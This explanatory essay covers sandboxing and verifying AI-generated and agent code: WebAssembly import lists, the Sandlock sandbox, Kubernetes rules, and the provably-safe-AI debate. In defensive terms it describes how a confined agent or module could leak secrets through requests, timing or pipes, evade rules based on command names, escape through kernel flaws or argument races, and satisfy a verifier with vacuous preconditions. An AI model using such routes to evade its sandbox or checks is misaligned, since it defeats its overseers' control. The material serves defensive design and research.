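Resource limits have to cover everything the program can use up. Fuel and a memory cap protect the host's machine, but an agent that calls outside services can also spend its owner's money or repeatedly restart a server, so Podala Narasimha recommends limiting its budget and how often it may act.

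### A module with no imports

WebAssembly can take away nearly all of a program's authority. Every module begins with a list of its imports, the things it needs from the host, such as functions to call. The host can read this list before running any of the code. The following module rates the strength of a password and imports nothing:

```wasm
(module
  (memory (export "memory") 1 16)
  (func (export "rate")
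    (param $start i32) (param $length i32) (result i32)
    ...))
```

The host writes the password into the module's memory, calls `rate` with the password's position and length, and gets a number back. The figures 1 and 16 mean that the memory starts at 64 KiB and can grow to at most 1 MiB.

WebAssembly has no instruction for opening a file, sending a message or reading the clock. A module can do these things only through functions that the host supplies, so a module without any can't do them. To ensure this, the host only has to check that the module's import list is empty and never put a function of its own into the module's table. Checking the import list takes almost no time and works for every program.

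If the engine is correct, the module can't corrupt the host, and it has no outside calls to misuse. It can still loop forever, so the host gives it a limited amount of fuel. The module also holds a password, which it can reveal only through its memory, the number it returns and the time it takes. The host can treat the memory and the number as secret and show the number only to the user. It then controls where that information goes without having to examine or certify how the module computed the number. The timing channel remains, but it matters only if someone else can measure when the module finishes.

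Nothing so far ensures that the rating is right. The module may rate `12345` as a strong password.

### Adding network access

Now suppose the module needs a dictionary of common passwords from another site, as in the example from Bastys and colleagues. The host adds one import:

```wasm
(import "host" "fetch"
  (func $fetch (param i32 i32) (result i32)))
```

The two parameters give the position and length of a web address in the module's memory. The module still passes validation and can't access the host's memory, but it can now send the user's password to anyone by writing it into an address.

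The host can restrict which servers the module may contact. Wang and Zheng (2026) present *Sandlock*, a sandbox for the commands that agents run on Linux. They explain that a list of permitted network addresses isn't enough, because an attacker's site may share an address with a legitimate one. Sandlock can therefore also restrict requests by site name and page. For encrypted connections, this works only if the program accepts a certificate from the sandbox.

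A module restricted to a short list of pages can still leak data to someone watching requests at the server. If the list has 1,000 pages, each request can carry about 10 bits, so 13 requests can leak a random 16-byte password. Even with a single permitted page, the module can send information through the timing and number of its requests.

A better solution for this task is to have the host fetch the dictionary and place it in the module's memory next to the password, so that the module needs no imports. If a program has to use the network itself, the host can let it do so first, then withdraw access before handing over the secret. Sandlock supports this for agents that download packages and then run tests.

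Other tasks need private data and the network throughout. Wang and Zheng let the host split such a task into stages connected by pipes, so that one stage reads the private data without network access and the next uses the network without access to the private files. They point out that Sandlock restricts what each stage may do, but not what passes through the pipe. If the first stage sends a password down the pipe, the second can send it on to anyone it is allowed to contact. To prevent that, the host has to track the data, as CaMeL does with labels.

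### Restricting calls that a program needs

Some programs need dangerous calls to do their job, so the host has to control how they use those calls. Podala Narasimha gives an example from Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. An agent may need to change how many copies of a service are running. Kubernetes's basic permissions can allow or forbid this, but they can't allow it while preventing the agent from setting the number to zero, which would shut the service down. Preventing that requires an extra rule that checks the number. Podala Narasimha puts the rule in Kubernetes itself, so that it still applies if the agent steals a credential and bypasses its usual tools.

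Erik Meijer, a programming language designer, proposes checking an agent's whole plan against such rules before any of it runs. Meijer would translate the rules into logic and have an automatic solver do the check. Checking the whole plan first prevents a rule violation from stopping a job halfway, which can happen when each call is tested just before it runs.

Rules based on command names are easy to evade. Sandlock can report to the host which command a program is about to run, but Wang and Zheng warn that a hostile program can rename a download tool or do the tool's work itself. They use the command's name only as a signal that the host should tighten the other limits.

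### A harmless module with a harmful answer

The password function with the hidden second password needs no imports, so it has no outside calls to misuse. It does harm only because a login server acts on its answer. The import list shows what a program can do directly, but not what other software does in response to its answers.

Ruling out this program requires a functional specification. If nobody has written a full one, the host can still state narrower requirements, such as the rule against shutting down the service.

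The host can also make some of a program's effects reversible. Sandlock can hold back all of a program's changes to files until the user has looked at them, then apply or discard them, but it can't take back a message the program has already sent. Podala Narasimha similarly recommends that agents propose changes for a person to review instead of making them directly. Such review helps against mistakes, but a hostile author can try to write changes that look harmless.

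### What agent sandboxes rely on

The sandboxes used for AI agents in 2025 and 2026 mostly confine code without checking it first. They differ mainly in how they handle system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system's kernel.

| Method | How it confines the program | Does it check the code first? | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-call filter, as in Sandlock | the kernel refuses forbidden requests | no | about 5 ms to start |
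| Container, as in Docker | the program has its own view of files and the network but shares the host's kernel | no | 44 times as long as Sandlock for a trivial command |
| User-space kernel, as in gVisor | a separate program answers system calls in place of the host's kernel | no | about 200 ms to start |
| Small virtual machine, as in Firecracker | the program runs on a kernel of its own | no | about 100 ms to start |
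| WebAssembly | validation and bounds checks keep the program in its own memory | yes, for isolation | more than twice LFI's slowdown on seven programs |

Wang and Zheng measured the figures for Sandlock and Docker on one workstation. They list start-up times for gVisor and Firecracker but didn't benchmark either. In their test with the Redis database, Sandlock caused no measurable slowdown, while Docker reached about 76% of normal throughput. When Sandlock's supervisor, a program outside the sandbox, had to approve each network message, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20. That delay hardly matters to an agent that waits at least a tenth of a second for each answer from its language model.

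Of these methods, only WebAssembly certifies anything about the program. A system-call filter is a small program, written in an older form of the BPF language, that the host supplies. The kernel checks this filter but not the agent's code.

Prasakis lists 22 sandboxes for agents. Twelve use virtual machines, seven share the host's kernel by default, one uses WebAssembly, and two combine methods. The list is skewed towards virtual machines because Prasakis was looking for products similar to SideKernel. The sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex and other major agents don't use virtual machines.

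WebAssembly is probably rare because agents depend on existing compilers, package managers and test suites. These tools come as ordinary machine code, which the checkers for Native Client and LFI would reject until someone rebuilt the tools. Wang and Zheng ran Python, Node and other common tools in Sandlock without changing them.

A host that doesn't check the code depends more on the software that contains it. In a container or behind a system-call filter, a program can escape through a single flaw in the host's kernel. Wang and Zheng don't try to protect against such flaws or against side channels, and they recommend a small virtual machine for hostile programs from many customers. A program in a virtual machine must normally also defeat the software that runs the machine before it can escape.

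A program can also evade the supervisor's check if the supervisor checks an argument in the program's memory, because another thread can change the argument before the kernel uses it. This is the same kind of mistake as reading an array's length twice in V8. For network requests, Sandlock's supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy and makes the connection itself using that copy.

### How many people use a sandbox?

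Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Among those users, 26 ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped, and 35 had never tried. Most of the 35 had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the protection wasn't worth the effort.

Prasakis recruited people for this informal survey through professional contacts, a start-up community and a university, and a third of them worked in security. The 38% result is therefore not a reliable estimate for all users. If people who work in security are more likely than others to use a sandbox, the true share is lower.

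The 33 people who had used a sandbox complained most often about getting the network to work, setting up their tools again and sharing files. The network and file-sharing problems are about how much authority to give the agent. Isolating an agent completely is easy for the user, but deciding which files and connections it needs takes work.

### Should an AI system have to prove its code safe?

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to go much further than confining code. In *Provably safe systems*, they argue that people should build powerful AI systems that provably meet requirements set by humans, and that this is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence. According to the news site The Decoder, such a system would have to prove at each step that its next action is safe.

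*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out a broader framework with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe in that world, and a verifier that checks whether the AI system meets the specification.

These proposals rely on the same fact as proof-carrying code, that checking a proof is easier than finding one. A host could therefore accept work from an AI system much more capable than itself without trusting that system. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls the software version "vericoding". A person writes the specification, an AI system writes the program and the proof, and the person needs only a small proof checker. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from programs to answers, each of which would come with a machine-checkable proof.

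Kamran and colleagues tried a modest form of this on generated code. Their system works as follows:

1. The user chooses a policy from a list, such as "no file path contains `..`", and can reuse it for every later request.
2. The policy becomes a precondition on each function that can affect the outside world.
3. A language model writes the program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier.
4. Dafny checks that every call meets its precondition. If one doesn't, the model sees the error and tries again, up to a limit of five attempts.

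In a test of the system on one task, GPT-4 had to append an externally supplied file name to a folder path. In ordinary Python, it wrote a function that accepts `../../etc/passwd`, which leads out of the folder to a system file. The Dafny version passed the verifier on the first attempt and cost about 11 cents.

GPT-4 satisfied the verifier by adding preconditions to its own function, which require the caller to make sure the file name is harmless. A hostile author could add a precondition that no input can meet. Any code would then pass, because the proof covers only inputs that meet the precondition. Kamran and colleagues confirmed that this hadn't happened in their test. A host that runs code from strangers should itself set the precondition of the outermost function, as in proof-carrying code.

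The policy takes little work to apply because it is the same for every program. A file library could also reject `..` at run time, so the main benefit of the proof is that the program can't fail halfway because a path contains `..`. But the user has to trust Dafny and the automatic solver it relies on, which are much larger than Necula and Lee's five-page checker. A ban on `..` also wouldn't have stopped Copilot's function from loading the private key. That would take a policy that names the key as a sensitive file.

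### The dispute over specifications

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols, while the worst dangers from AI are in the physical world. His example is the computer that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land safely. By one analysis, even perfect software would remove only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

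Tegmark and Omohundro suggested DNA-making machines that provably can't produce anything dangerous. Dickson argues that predicting the effect of a new virus would require simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, a leading project simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from detailed measurements of a real body, which nobody can yet make.

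Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a popular software testing tool, shares many of these doubts. In his 2024 talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that even a small language model is far too large for today's verification tools. He also objects that the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues only moves the problem, since someone still has to show that the model of the world is accurate. He would rather spend the time studying the threats directly.

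A similar problem arises in software alone. To prove that a module with network access will never trigger an unknown flaw in someone else's server, a host would need a specification that describes every server the module might reach, including flaws that nobody has discovered. The host can prove that the module sends requests only in a certain form, but a request in that form may still crash a faulty server.

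A reader's comment published with Dickson's article objects that the article attacks a stronger claim than the proposals make. The comment quotes narrower examples, such as a DNA machine that can't produce certain known pathogens and a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. The login example is close to the password function, and a proof is practical there, at least for the software. But the proof still depends on details such as who sets the password's length.

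Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers don't need to prove things about arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be easy to verify. He said his main aim was to protect infrastructure, including software, hardware and cryptography, from attacks by AI. He also wanted AI systems to supply proofs with the code and designs they produce, so that a trusted program could check the proofs with little computation.

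Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds disagree less about verifying code than their titles suggest. Dickson wants work on it to continue, especially for software that runs power plants and water treatment. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety research. He expects machine learning systems to keep outperforming explicit programs at some tasks, and those systems would remain unverified. His argument about the size of language models concerns proofs about the AI system itself, so it doesn't apply to a short program that the system writes.

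Dickson also argues that a proof may describe a different machine from the one the user is using. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the company is running the system it verified. A host that receives a program doesn't have this problem, because it has the exact code it will run, though it must still trust its own compiler and hardware.

### How the positions have changed

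In *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024) imagined that in 2025 developers would train a special version of Meta's Llama 4 to turn existing software into proven replacements. General models have since become good at writing proofs without such training, which supports Omohundro's optimism about proof writing. This progress doesn't refute Dickson, who expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help with specifications and models of the world.

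The same progress led Dalrymple to change the plans for Safeguarded AI, a programme he was then directing at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general models had improved faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to develop specialised ones. It would build verification tools instead, and he suggests a verified firewall for power grids and water systems as a first demonstration. He adds that a proof checker is much harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

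The programme has also become less hopeful about making proofs a condition for using powerful AI. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to build a consensus that such systems should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what they do. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) now considers a timely international consensus less likely and emphasises making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Tegmark still favours a legal requirement, and argues in *Provably Safe AI* that artificial general intelligence should be illegal unless its makers can at least give a numerical limit on the risk, as drug makers must.

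Supporters of verification now also put more emphasis on the specification. Ammann expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will depend on specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and examine. Part of ARIA's programme therefore aims to help people write and review them. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, also wants to combine AI with formal proof, and finds two main obstacles to programming with AI. It is difficult to state what a program should do, and models produce false information. A proof checker can catch such errors only where someone has stated what is true.
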